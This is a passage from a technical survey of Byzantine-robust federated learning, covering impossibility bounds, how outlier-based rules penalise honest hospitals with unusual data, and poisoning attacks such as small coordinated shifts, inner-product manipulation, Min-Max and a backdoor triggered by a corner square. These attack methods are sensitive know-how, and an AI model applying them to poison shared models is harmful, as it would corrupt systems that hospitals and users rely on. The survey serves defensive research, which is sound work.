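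Checking how a client computed its update therefore requires a record that binds the update to a particular input and procedure. The client must fix the input before it learns whether anyone will check, or it could search afterwards for data that produces the update. Such a record makes the two histories in the proof distinguishable, because a client that made up $x_i$ would generally have no recorded input from which the procedure produces $x_i$. Commitments can fix the input without revealing it, and replaying the procedure can test whether that input produces $x_i$. Su and colleagues do not examine whether the input itself was genuine.

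Recasens and colleagues partly tie each update to a known input. The server gives every client the same 100 labelled examples to train on along with their own data. It then tests whether each update is more similar to the gradients of those examples than to those of examples the client never received. With 100 clients, ten of them free-riders, this method reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94, well above those for update length. However, a free-rider that trained only on the 100 examples evaded detection. The test can show that a client trained on the server's examples, but not that it also trained on its own data, which the server wanted in the model.

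### Limiting damage and verifying work

This doesn't mean outlier-based rules are defective. *PRoVeFL* (2026) describes their purpose as protecting the global model from malicious updates, and *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) requires a robust rule to give a good estimate of the honest clients' updates. Both aims, like the formal guarantee, concern only the combined result. The poor results under the mimic attack are consistent with the theory, because the permitted error grows with the differences between honest clients, and sorting the data by digit makes those differences large.

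Limiting damage may be enough for a federation that only wants a usable model, but one that pays hospitals for their training or expels them for cheating has to know what each hospital did. Nakamura notes that many federations currently rely on established relationships and legal contracts, which provide no technical check that a member performed the agreed training.

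## Honest clients with unusual data

Outlier-based rules can spoil a model even when nobody attacks. Karimireddy and colleagues show this with an example in which nearly equal numbers of clients hold +1 and −1. If 11 clients submit +1 and 10 submit −1, the mean is 1/21, or about 0.05. Both medians return +1 because one more client submitted it. Krum also returns +1, since a client that sent +1 has ten others at distance zero and a client that sent −1 has only nine. If one client then changes from +1 to −1, the mean moves from about 0.05 to −0.05, but the output of all three rules jumps from +1 to −1.

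Krum and the medians work well when some update is representative of the group. Here no update is representative, because each one is about 1 away from the mean. Centred clipping, which keeps part of every update, does better. Starting from 0 with τ = 0.5, it halves all 21 values and returns about 0.02.

### How rare classes disappear

The same thing happens in a real training run. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier on the MNIST digits with 20 honest clients (24 according to their appendix) and no attackers. They removed images so that each digit had about half as many as the one before, which made the most common digit 500 times as frequent as the rarest. Then they sorted the images by digit and divided them equally among the clients in that order. About half the clients held only the most common digit, while the five rarest digits, roughly 3% of the images, all went to one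 client.

| Rule | Accuracy, similar clients | Accuracy, clients split by digit |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The models lost accuracy on the rare digits. The test images were as unbalanced as the training images, so the two most common digits made up about 75% of the test set and the three most common about 88%. A model that classified two or three digits correctly and little else would score 80% or 83%, and Karimireddy and colleagues confirm that the weak rules produced roughly this kind of model. On a test with equal numbers of all ten digits, such a model would score only 20–30%.

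Larger batches bring the gradients of clients with similar data closer together, but they don't solve this problem. If a client holds only sevens, computing its gradient from more sevens doesn't bring that gradient closer to the others.

### Why no rule can always be right

Although centred clipping passed this test, no rule can completely solve the problem, as a small example shows. Suppose ten clients each submit one number, with eight sending 0 and two sending 10.

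- If all ten clients are honest, the right answer is their mean, which is 2.
- If the two that sent 10 are attackers, the right answer is the mean of the other eight, which is 0.

The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so a rule must return the same output $\hat{x}$. The errors in the two cases add up to at least the distance between the right answers:

$$|\hat{x} - 0| + |\hat{x} - 2| \ge 2 .$$

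At least one of the errors is therefore 1 or more. Choosing the output at random doesn't help, because the same inequality holds for the average errors. The server minimizes its worst-case error by returning 1, which is wrong by 1 in either case. The median returns 0, which is correct if the two clients are attackers and wrong by 2 if they are honest. The plain mean returns 2, so its errors are reversed.

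This proof has the same form as the earlier one about made-up updates, but those updates could be harmless. Here the right model differs between the two histories, and the server cannot distinguish them, so it cannot reliably produce the right model.

Rance and Svoboda (2025), in *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, give a version in which the task is uncertain. Six clients train a model to compute the logical OR of two bits, and one combination of bits occurs only in the sixth client's data. If the task were instead to return the second bit, the correct answers would be the same for all the data the first five clients hold, but opposite for the sixth client's special combination. The sixth client's update, which is essential for learning OR, would then train the model to make a mistake, even though the server would receive exactly the same six updates. A test for anomalies among the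 updates therefore can't accept this client and also reject every attack.

### The limit for a whole training run

The example generalises easily. If a share δ of the clients sends some value $D$ and the rest send 0, the two possible answers are $\delta D$ and 0, so the squared error is at least $(\delta D/2)^2$ in one of the cases. If everyone is honest, the heterogeneity is $\zeta^2 = \delta(1-\delta)D^2$. Substituting this gives a squared error of at least

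$$\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4(1-\delta)} \;\ge\; \frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{4} .$$

With eight clients at 0 and two at 10, δ is 0.2 and ζ² is 16, so the left-hand side is 1, as before.

Karimireddy and colleagues extend this argument from one round to a complete training run. Their Theorem III covers every training method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. For any such method, there are honest clients with heterogeneity at most ζ² and a fraction δ of attackers for which the final model $\hat{w}$ satisfies

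$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(\hat{w})\|^2 \;\ge\; C\,\delta\,\zeta^2 ,$$

where $f$ is the honest clients' average loss, whose gradient would be zero at the optimum, and $C$ is a fixed positive number.

To see how the proof works, suppose the model has a single weight $w$. Eight clients have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, which is lowest at 0, and two have $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2 - 10w$, which is lowest at 10. If everyone is honest, the best weight is 2. If the two are attackers who pretend to have such data, the best weight is 0. In every round the attackers compute the gradient $w - 10$, as honest clients with that loss would.

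The server gets the same replies in both cases for every value of $w$ it tries, so it can't tell the cases apart with more rounds or more computing power. More data per client doesn't help either, because the gradients in this example are already exact. More data did help in the result by Yin and colleagues, but that result assumes similar clients.

The bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training with a suitable robust rule reduces the squared gradient norm to the order of δζ², at least when each client computes its gradient without sampling noise.

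### When the honest clients drift apart

Theorem III assumes that the heterogeneity never exceeds a fixed ceiling ζ², whatever the current weights. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues point out that this fails even for a task as simple as least-squares regression. In their example, one client's gradient at weight $w$ is $w$ and the other's is always 0. The mean gradient is $w/2$, so the heterogeneity is $w^2/4$, which grows without limit as $w$ grows.

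They replace the fixed ceiling with a condition called (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity:

$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H}\|\nabla f_i(w) - \nabla f(w)\|^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\|\nabla f(w)\|^2 .$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest clients and $f_i$ is the loss of client $i$. The left-hand side is the heterogeneity at the current weights. $G^2$ limits the heterogeneity at the best model, and $B^2$ limits how fast heterogeneity can grow as the model moves away from that point. The least-squares example satisfies the condition with $G = 0$ and $B^2 = 1$.

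With this condition, the attacker fraction that any method can tolerate falls from one half to

$$\frac{1}{2 + B^2} ,$$

which is one third for $B^2 = 1$ and one tenth for $B^2 = 8$. At or above this breakdown point, the error can be arbitrarily large. Below it, with $q$ attackers among $n$ clients, the honest clients' loss can still exceed its minimum by at least

$$\frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{q}{n - (2 + B^2)\,q}\cdot G^2 ,$$

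where $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. With 100 clients and ten attackers, the middle fraction is 1/8 for $B^2 = 0$ and 1/2 for $B^2 = 6$.

An honest majority can be too small because many honest clients may have losses that barely depend on the weight being trained. In the proof, most clients have a nearly flat loss of this kind. Suppose 80 out of 100 clients do. Of the other 20, ten send gradients that move the weight toward 0 and ten send gradients that move it toward some distant value, and one of these groups consists of attackers. The 80 are honest, but their gradients barely affect the result, so the server must in effect choose between two groups of ten.

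A bound of this kind describes the worst case that its assumptions allow, and results on ordinary tasks can be much better. Allouah and colleagues trained a least-squares model with seven honest clients, each holding one different data point, and three attackers. A strong robust method withstood four well-known attacks, even though theory that assumes a fixed ceiling on how much honest clients' gradients differ gives no guarantee for this task.

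A newer result separates the part of the error that training can remove from the part it can't. Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, divide the length of the final gradient into an optimisation error, which shrinks as clients compute more gradients, and a Byzantine error, which never goes away. They prove that the Byzantine error is at least of order

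$$\sqrt{c\,\delta}\;\zeta ,$$

where $c$ is again smaller for a more robust rule. Squaring this gives $c\,\delta\,\zeta^2$, which is Theorem III with the quality of the rule made explicit. In this version δ is the server's estimate of the attacker fraction, which must be at least as high as the true one. A server that overestimates it to be safe therefore gets a weaker guarantee.

### Mixing updates before aggregation

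The theorem leaves room for rules that do much better than Krum and the medians did on the unbalanced digits. Bucketing, the remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose, takes three steps:

1. The server shuffles the updates and divides them into small groups.
2. It averages the updates within each group.
3. It applies the usual rule to these averages.

If the same 21 clients with +1 and −1 are randomly grouped in pairs, with one client left over, many pairs contain one client of each kind and average to 0. The median of the 11 resulting values is 0 unless every pair contains two clients of the same kind, which happens in fewer than one shuffle in a thousand.

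With pairs, accuracy on the unbalanced digits rose from 89.9% to 93.3% for Krum, from 80.4% to 95.6% for the coordinate-wise median, and from 82.6% to 97.3% for the geometric median. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that the rules no longer prevented the model from learning rare digits. However, the five most common digits made up about 97% of the test images, so a model could reach about 97% accuracy without recognising any of the other five.

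Grouping also lets attackers do more damage, because one attacker taints the average of its whole group. With groups of $b$ clients, the expected squared distance between two honest averages falls by a factor of $b$, but the share of tainted averages can rise by the same factor. If 10 of 100 clients are attackers, they can taint 10 of 50 averages, or 20%, when clients are grouped in pairs. In groups of five, they can taint 10 of 20, which is half, and the medians lose their guarantee. The proof for Krum requires a tainted share below one quarter, so in this example Krum can use groups of at most two and the medians groups of at most four.

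Bucketing is even harder to use in small federations. With four hospitals and one attacker, averaging the hospitals in pairs leaves two averages, one of which includes the attacker's contribution. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* points out that this rules out bucketing in that case, and also for six hospitals with two attackers.

Bucketing works best when the clients' differences roughly cancel out, and it does little for a small minority. If eight clients send 0 and two send 10, pairing them produces five averages, at most two of which differ from 0, so the median is still 0. If all ten clients are honest, the median should be compared with their true average of 2, and it is as far off as it was without bucketing.

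In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues criticise bucketing for relying on luck, since an unfavourable shuffle can leave the groups as different as the original updates. They propose nearest-neighbour mixing instead, which replaces each update with the average of the $n - q$ updates closest to it, counting itself. In the example with 21 clients and $q = 4$, each average covers 17 updates. Updates of +1 become about 0.29 and updates of −1 become about −0.18, so the median is 0.29 instead of 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that this step gives Krum and the medians an error of the best possible order, without random shuffling. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for robust federated learning, includes it as a ready-made step to run before rules such as Multi-Krum.

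Mixing makes the honest updates that the rule receives more alike, but it adds no information about which clients are honest. It can reduce a rule's error to the limit set by Theorem III, but not below it.

### When one model suits everybody

Aggregation can also avoid the limit if the honest clients stop disagreeing as training proceeds, because the error depends on how much they disagree. If a single model can fit every honest client's data, each client's gradient is zero at that model, so the gradients no longer differ. Late in training, the honest updates are then all small, and a large harmful update stands out.

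Karimireddy and colleagues express this by requiring the heterogeneity to be at most $B^2\|\nabla f(w)\|^2$, which is (G,B)-gradient dissimilarity with $G = 0$. Their Theorem IV proves that training then approaches a point where the honest clients' average gradient is zero, despite the attackers, provided that

$$B^2 < \frac{1}{60\,c\,\delta} .$$

The two clients in the impossibility example can't satisfy this requirement, because a single weight cannot be both 0 and 10. A larger model might have one weight for each kind of data. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that most realistic models are overparameterised, meaning they have enough weights to fit all their training data. In their experiments on MNIST, widening the network lowered the measured $B^2$.

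The assumption is plausible when the model is large compared with the data and the clients agree on the right answer for any given input. Handwritten digit recognition comes close, because people nearly always agree on which digit an image shows. The assumption is much less plausible when two hospitals label the same borderline scan differently, or when people continue the same sentence in different ways, as phone keyboard users do. In those cases no model, however large, can give every client a loss of zero. Small models such as logistic regression, which are common in medicine, often can't fit all their data either.

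Even when one model can fit everyone, the condition on $B^2$ is hard to meet if only a few clients hold a certain kind of data. For example, ten honest hospitals might train a model with one weight for adults' scans and another for children's. Eight of them treat only adults and two treat only children. One model can fit all ten perfectly because the weights don't interfere with each other. But once the adults' weight is right, only the two children's hospitals still have non-zero gradients, and the heterogeneity is four times the squared mean gradient. $B^2$ is therefore 4, and Theorem IV applies only if $c\,\delta$ is below 1/240. Even with $c = 1$, fewer than one client in 240 can be an attacker.

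The coordinate-wise median would never train the children's weight, because eight of the ten gradients for it are always zero. Two attackers could also claim to treat children and push that weight the other way, so that two honest clients would face two attackers on that weight. This agrees with the breakdown point of Allouah and colleagues, which is 1/6 for $B^2 = 4$, or two attackers among twelve clients. To protect what the model learns from rare data, honest clients must outnumber attackers both overall and among the clients that claim to have that data.

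Karimireddy and colleagues respond that the condition isn't a severe restriction in practice, because one can assume a smaller $B^2$ and allow a non-zero ζ². That is correct, but it brings back the error of order δζ² that the argument was meant to remove. Overparameterisation is a good reason to expect better than worst-case results on knowledge that many clients share, but a much weaker reason to expect them on knowledge that only a few clients have.

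### Who bears the cost

A false rejection occurs when the aggregation rule excludes an update that an honest client computed correctly. Rance and Svoboda found in their experiment with the OR function that both Krum and the trimmed mean rejected the sixth client, although nobody was attacking. The model's accuracy stayed at 100% on the other five clients' data but fell to 50% on the sixth client's. Accuracy over all the data was 92%, so someone checking only that figure might not have noticed the problem.

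This is an artificial case built to show the problem. On census data, the same rules had only a small effect. The gap in accuracy between common and uncommon records grew by about 0.5 percentage points with Krum and 2 with the trimmed mean, but by 52 with a third defence, which limits the length of updates and adds random noise.

False rejections become more frequent as clients differ more. The detector in *SMTFL* (2025) found more than 97% of malicious clients but misclassified more honest ones when the data were highly imbalanced. The problem is worse if the federation gives more weight to clients the model serves badly. In *FUSE*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a scheme in which each client multiplies its update by its loss, so the worst-served clients send the longest updates. A filter that removes long updates can therefore remove the clients the scheme is meant to help. Across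 four datasets and seven attacks, the filter rejected 22–36% of the updates from the fifth of honest clients with the highest loss, and up to 92% under the attack that hurt them most. It caught only 61–69% of the attackers' updates.

Sun, Liu and colleagues' alternative rejected at most 10% of those honest updates on average, but the server needs a small set of trusted labelled examples to run it. They also tested what happens when the server keeps assuming four attackers per round while the true number falls from four to zero. Accuracy held steady, but the filter rejected honest clients in place of the missing attackers. In the worst case, the share of the honest clients' weighted influence that survived the filter fell from 84% to 61%.

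Results on real hospital data are more mixed. The table shows results from *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* for federations in which every hospital was honest but the server guarded against one attacker. All hospitals counted equally. The heart-disease column gives accuracy. The breast-cancer column gives how often the model correctly ranked two patients' survival. The skin column gives accuracy averaged over lesion types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

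| Rule | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 70.9% | 82.0% | 49.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8% | 79.2% | 44.3% |
| Geometric median | 70.1% | 79.7% | 44.2% |
| Krum | cannot run | 69.0% | 23.2% |
| Multi-Krum | cannot run | 81.2% | 48.0% |
| Centred clipping | 73.4% | 81.9% | 49.4% |

Krum lost more than half of its accuracy on the skin lesion data, while centred clipping lost almost no accuracy on any dataset, as on the MNIST digits. On the heart disease data, several robust rules did better than averaging.

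The hospital with the most unusual updates lost influence, and it was not always the smallest. In the heart disease task, the Swiss hospital, with 30 training patients, had only half to two thirds of an equal share of influence. In the skin lesion task, the largest centre held 53% of all images, but its influence fell to less than half of an equal share under both medians. Accuracy on the smallest centre's own patients rose from 77% with averaging to 91% with the geometric median. Multi-Krum excluded another centre, which held about 10% of the images, in every round. In the breast cancer task, Krum chose the update from Canada, the smallest region, with 40 patients, in almost three quarters of the rounds.

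Weighting hospitals by their number of patients can leave the small ones with no influence on the result. When one skin centre held more than half of the weight, the weighted median returned that centre's update. Accuracy at the second-largest centre was 43%, down from 74% with weighted averaging. The five smaller centres would have lost less than one percentage point of accuracy by leaving the federation.

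Some researchers object to outlier-based rules on ethical grounds as well as technical ones. A client's data change little from round to round, so a rule tends to discount the same client repeatedly, whereas random errors would even out across clients over time. Rance and Svoboda saw some honest clients rank consistently below others in Krum's scoring even when they had divided the data at random. This harms the people whose cases the model has seen least, who may be members of a small ethnic group or patients with a rare disease. Their data could also improve the model most for others like them.

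Rance and Svoboda take seriously the objection that an undefended model may also fail honest clients with unusual data. They designed an attack in which one client tries to make the model work badly for a chosen group. On census data with women as the target, the attack widened the accuracy gap by 53 points under plain averaging but by less than 2 points under the trimmed mean, and under Krum the gap narrowed slightly. Here the defence was clearly worth using, but they see no way to know in advance which datasets will behave like the census data and which like the OR example. They also tried rejecting updates that made the model less fair. This failed in a similar constructed case, because an update with rare data can make the model temporarily less fair before it makes it fairer.

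When a rule always rejects a hospital's updates, the model can become much less accurate for that hospital's patients. In the hospital experiments, leaving a hospital out of training lowered accuracy on its patients by up to 34 percentage points for heart disease and 42 for skin lesions. Such a loss may barely change the federation's average accuracy, so *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* recommends measuring the model's accuracy separately at every hospital.

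## Harmful updates that stay within the normal spread

An attacker can look like an ordinary honest client. In the example with seven clients, Multi-Krum drops the attacker's −10 and returns 1.33, the mean of the six honest values. If the attacker instead sends 0.8, which matches an honest client's value, the honest 3.0 has the highest Krum score. Multi-Krum then wrongly drops the honest 3.0 and returns 0.97, so the moderate value does more damage than the extreme one.

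Honest updates vary, so any outlier-based rule that accepts most of them must tolerate some distance from the centre, and attackers can submit harmful updates within that distance. The attacks researchers have designed since 2019 differ mainly in how they estimate the tolerated distance and in which direction they push the update.

### Small shifts in one direction

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, measured the available room in standard deviations. For each weight $j$, the attackers estimate the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the honest values. They then all submit the same vector, with entries

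$$\mu_j + z\,\sigma_j .$$

If the clients have similar data, the attackers can estimate both quantities from the updates their own devices would have sent without the attack, so they don't need to see other clients' updates.

At $z = 1$, this vector is as far from the honest mean as a typical honest update. Its squared distance from the mean is $z^2\zeta^2$, where $\zeta^2$ here includes sampling noise. Its average squared distance from an honest update is $(1 + z^2)\zeta^2$, which at $z = 1$ equals $2\zeta^2$, the average squared distance between two independent honest updates.

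As in the mimic attack, identical copies lower each other's Krum scores, so Krum favours the malicious update. With 51 clients, ten attackers and $q = 10$, an honest client scores about $39 \times 2\zeta^2 = 78\zeta^2$, while an attacker scores about $30 \times 2\zeta^2 = 60\zeta^2$.

The shift is harmful because the attackers all deviate in the same direction, round after round. Honest clients deviate just as far, but in different directions, so their deviations largely cancel. To measure the effect of the shift alone, Baruch and colleagues applied it to every client and averaged the results. On CIFAR-10, a shift of half a standard deviation lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 28.4%, and a full standard deviation lowered it to 20.9%. On MNIST, where clients agree more closely, the same two shifts lowered accuracy from 96.1% to 89.0% and 82.4%, respectively.

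In the attack on CIFAR-10, 20% of the clients shifted their updates by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28% of its original value under plain averaging, 45% under a trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. Averaging did best because it diluted the shift to 0.2 standard deviations, whereas Krum can pass on the whole shift when it selects an attacker's update. A server can't rely on averaging, though, because a single attacker can defeat it by sending an extreme update.

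Baruch and colleagues also planted a backdoor, using 12 attackers among 51 clients and shifts of at most 0.2 standard deviations. The trigger was a bright square in the corner of a picture. On MNIST, the model gave at least 99.9% of marked pictures the attackers' label under the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan, while ordinary accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor worked on 81–95% of marked pictures, but ordinary accuracy fell to 52–56%, which a server might have noticed if it knew what accuracy to expect. Averaging again resisted the attack better. The backdoor worked on 37% of marked pictures on MNIST and 7% on CIFAR-10, although a stronger version of the attack reached 100% on MNIST.

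### Reversing the direction of training

A rule can return a vector close to the honest mean and still move the model the wrong way. A small gradient step lowers the honest clients' loss only if the output $\hat{x}$ points broadly in the same direction as the honest mean $\bar{x}$, meaning that their inner product is positive. Closeness ensures this if

$$\|\hat{x} - \bar{x}\| < \|\bar{x}\| ,$$

but the honest mean shrinks towards zero as training converges, while sampling noise and differences between clients remain. At some point the permitted error can exceed the length of the honest mean, and the output may then point backwards.

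*Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) describes inner-product manipulation, in which attackers try to make the aggregate's inner product with the true gradient negative. In one example, three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which came from an honest client but has the opposite sign to the honest mean. The attackers can send extreme values here because the median does not depend on how far below −0.1 they are.

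Attackers can provably reverse the median's expected direction when the true gradient is small compared with the noise. With 25 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, this works if every entry of the true gradient is smaller than about 0.29 standard deviations of the honest values.

Against Krum, the attackers instead send identical small steps in the wrong direction that stay close to the honest updates. The theorem for this case requires more than 884 honest clients if the reversed step is a tenth as long as the honest mean. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, however, the attack succeeded with only 14 honest clients and 11 attackers.

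Xie and colleagues argue that limiting distance is not enough to protect training, though they don't dispute the earlier guarantees. Their argument is consistent with the convergence results for robust rules, which show only that training approaches a region around the optimum. Attackers may be able to move the model within that region.

*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) expresses both kinds of attack in one formula. Every attacker sends

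$$\bar{x} + a\,v ,$$

where $a$ sets the strength and $v$ the direction. For the small-shift attack, $v$ contains the standard deviations with a minus sign. For inner-product manipulation, $v = -\bar{x}$, so $a = 1.1$ means that each attacker sends $-0.1\,\bar{x}$.

### Optimising against the rule

Attackers who know which rule the server uses can do better than a fixed formula. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) treat each round as an optimisation problem. The attackers estimate which way the shared model would move without them, then look for updates that push the rule's output as far as possible in the opposite direction. On MNIST, this raised the error of a neural network trained with Krum from 11% to 75%.

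The attack doesn't contradict the proofs for the median and the trimmed mean because, as Fang and colleagues point out, those proofs give only the order of the error and leave out constant factors, so a bound a hundred times larger has the same order. They also tested attackers who know only the data and updates on the clients they control, and attackers who guess the wrong aggregation rule. Updates designed for one rule often harmed models trained with other rules, to varying degrees.

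Virat Shejwalkar and Amir Houmansadr's Min-Max attack (2021) keeps a malicious update within the spread of the honest ones. *DISBELIEVE* (Joshi, Upadhya and colleagues, 2023) explains that the attacker adds a deviation to an update and scales it so that the result is no further from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other. A test that rejects clients for being too far from some other client can't exclude this attacker without also excluding at least one honest client. The related Min-Sum attack instead limits the sum of the distances from the malicious update to the honest ones.

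Joshi and colleagues replaced the fixed deviation with one learned from data. Their attackers train a model to maximise its classification error, but keep it within a distance they estimate from honest results of the clients they control. They tested the attack on chest X-rays, skin lesions and breast tissue, with three or four attackers among ten clients. It reduced classification performance by up to 28% despite defences that included Krum and the trimmed mean.

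### How small biases add up

A limit on each update does not limit the total change over many rounds. Suppose two of 20 clients are attackers and the server limits every update to length τ before averaging. The attackers can then shift the average by at most $2\tau/20$ per round. If they want to move the model a distance $D$, and nothing pulls it back, they need at least

$$\frac{D}{2\tau/20} = \frac{10D}{\tau}$$

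rounds. A target 5 units away takes at least 100 rounds at τ = 0.5, 50 rounds at τ = 1 and 10 rounds at τ = 5. Even the slowest of these attacks would have time to finish in a typical training run on phones.

Lowering τ also limits the 18 honest clients, which together can move the model by at most $18\tau/20$ per round. Once τ is so low that the server shortens every update, halving it again halves the influence of both groups, so the attackers' share of the total stays at one tenth. A threshold reduces that share only when the attackers' updates would otherwise be longer than the honest ones.

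The calculation ignores the honest clients' opposing gradients, which can stop an attack completely. Suppose the model has one weight $w$ and all 18 honest clients have the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, so each sends the gradient $w$. If the two attackers always push the weight upward with gradients of size τ, the gradients cancel when $18w = 2\tau$. The weight stops at τ/9, which is about 0.06 at τ = 0.5 and 0.56 at τ = 5.

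Honest clients' updates counteract a malicious change only when it affects behaviour that their data cover. If no honest client has pictures with the attacker's mark, their updates do little to reverse a change to a weight that affects only such pictures, so a backdoor can build up slowly.

### The threshold in practice

Raynal and Troncoso tested the trade-off on MNIST with 20 participants, two of them attackers, over 50 epochs. The attackers tried to set all the model's weights to zero by sending updates that cancelled out everyone else's. The defences were a norm bound of 1, Multi-Krum, and self-centred clipping, which adapts centred clipping to networks without a server by having each participant use its own update as the reference point.

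When the participants had different data, the model did not learn during the attack under any of the defences, but it still moved closer to the attackers' target. Under Multi-Krum, its distance from that target approached zero. When the participants had similar data, they learned, but the attackers also made progress, though more slowly.

Raynal and Troncoso then varied τ for self-centred clipping. They measured learning without an attack and the attackers' progress in a separate run.

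| Threshold τ | Learning without an attack | Attackers' progress in 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | Very slow |
| 1 | Partial | Partial |
| 5 | Fast | Almost complete control |

None of the three thresholds both allowed fast learning and kept the attackers out. Raynal and Troncoso also analyse this conflict formally. With τ = 1, the attackers didn't take over the whole model, but Raynal and Troncoso judged that the attackers had moved it far enough to control a few weights and perhaps insert a backdoor.

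Adjusting τ automatically can let attackers raise it. In one version of self-centred clipping, each participant recalculates τ in every round from the spread of the updates it receives, including the attackers' updates. Attackers almost tripled the average τ by deliberately increasing disagreement. Raynal and Troncoso conclude that this would make a subsequent attack about three times as fast.

They also recreated a published system for predicting diabetes, with ten participants, two of them attackers. Under all three defences, the model's error settled at 32%, as low as the best error in the original publication. But the models had learned nothing useful. They predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, and the error was only 32% because most patients in the test data don't have diabetes. Measuring the share of diabetic patients the model detected, which was zero, would have revealed the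 failure.

In a third test, 11 cars trained a model to predict the steering angle from a photograph of the road, and one was an attacker. Under Multi-Krum and the norm bound, the final model always predicted an angle of zero. Its error was more than twice that of the original system, but Raynal and Troncoso trained for 300 epochs instead of 3,000, which may explain part of the gap.

Like the mimic attackers, the attackers in these experiments see other clients' updates before sending their own, which many real systems wouldn't allow. Raynal and Troncoso respond that attackers can estimate the current updates from earlier rounds, and cite previous work in which using estimates made little difference to the result.

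### Newer rules and attacks without coordination

Researchers have responded to these attacks with more elaborate filters, and attackers have adapted. *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024) targets several newer defences, including centred clipping, with and without bucketing, and FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates don't fit their earlier ones. As in Min-Max, the malicious updates stay within a bound, here either the largest distance between honest updates or the clipping limit.

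Most of these attacks require the attackers to exchange information. Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (*XFED*, 2026) consider this unrealistic for phones, because an attacker who wanted 20% of a million devices would have to coordinate 200,000 of them without being noticed. In their attack, malware on each phone works alone. It computes the honest update and then shifts it in the opposite direction. It bases the size of the shift on how much the shared model has changed from round to round, since those changes reflect the size of typical honest updates. Every client receives the shared model, so the malware needs no access to other clients or knowledge of the server's aggregation rule.

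The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost on MNIST when 20% of clients were attackers and all clients had similar data. Accuracy without an attack was between 93% and 96%. SignGuard and FLAME are newer filters, and FLTrust compares each update with one that the server computes from its own trusted examples. A dash marks combinations that Mouri and colleagues did not report.

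| Defence | Attack without coordination (Mouri and colleagues) | Min-Max | Small shift (Baruch and colleagues) | Optimised attack (Fang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 81.4 | 17.7 | 5.0 | 85.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 | 11.4 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 13.6 | 6.9 | 21.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 9.1 | 7.7 | 11.9 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 5.3 | – |
| FLAME | 79.2 | 34.1 | 11.3 | – |
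| FLTrust | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 | – |

The two newer filters did almost no better than plain averaging against the new attack, while the three older rules limited the loss to 12–15 points. The older attack by Fang and colleagues damaged the median and the trimmed mean more than the new attack did, so coordinating and knowing the rule still help attackers in some cases. For servers without trusted examples, Mouri and colleagues recommend Multi-Krum, provided that fewer than 20% of clients are attackers.

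Most of these experiments simulate a few dozen clients that all take part in every round, unlike the malware scenario. Mouri and colleagues also simulated 50,000 clients on two datasets, with 500 taking part in each round, and their attack again did more damage than the other attacks in almost every case.

### Defences designed for subtle attacks

*EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter for attackers who behave honestly in some rounds and maliciously in others. The server reduces each update to two numbers, its components along the two directions in which the updates vary most, and groups nearby points into clusters. It must already know that at least two clients are honest, and it uses their updates to set the cluster size and identify the honest cluster.

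They tested it on the small-shift attack, Min-Max and an attack originally designed for news recommendation. On CIFAR-10, with up to 10% of clients sending small shifts, its accuracy was 81.0%, compared with 81.6% without an attack. Krum reached 73.3%, while averaging, the median and the trimmed mean stayed below 38%. Baruch and colleagues had found the opposite order, with averaging best and Krum worst. The two experiments used different models and numbers of attackers, so neither ranking holds for small shifts in general.

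Reducing updates to two numbers lets attackers stay close to the honest clients in those two directions while deviating in all the others. Zhang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind in which the attackers knew the rule and the honest updates. With up to 60% of clients malicious, the defence reached 94.7% accuracy, compared with 70–76% for the other methods. This is encouraging, but the defence's designers chose the attack, and the result depends on the server really knowing some honest clients.

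The defence by Shome and Eiers requires most clients to be honest, but the server doesn't need to know which ones are. The server passes each update through lossy compression and measures how the update changes. It gives less weight to clients whose updates respond differently from the majority's, then takes a weighted median. Shome and Eiers tested the defence with 25 clients, nine of them malicious, on six attacks: small shifts, inner-product manipulation, Min-Max, Min-Sum and two more recent ones. The defence had the highest accuracy in 7 of 18 combinations of dataset and attack, and was within 1.7 percentage points of the best method in the others.

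These main tests used similar data for all clients, which makes unusual updates easier to recognise. The inner-product attack was also not subtle, because each attacker sent the honest mean with its sign reversed and multiplied by ten. As Shome and Eiers acknowledge, compression adds no information to an update, so this is still a test of the submitted values.

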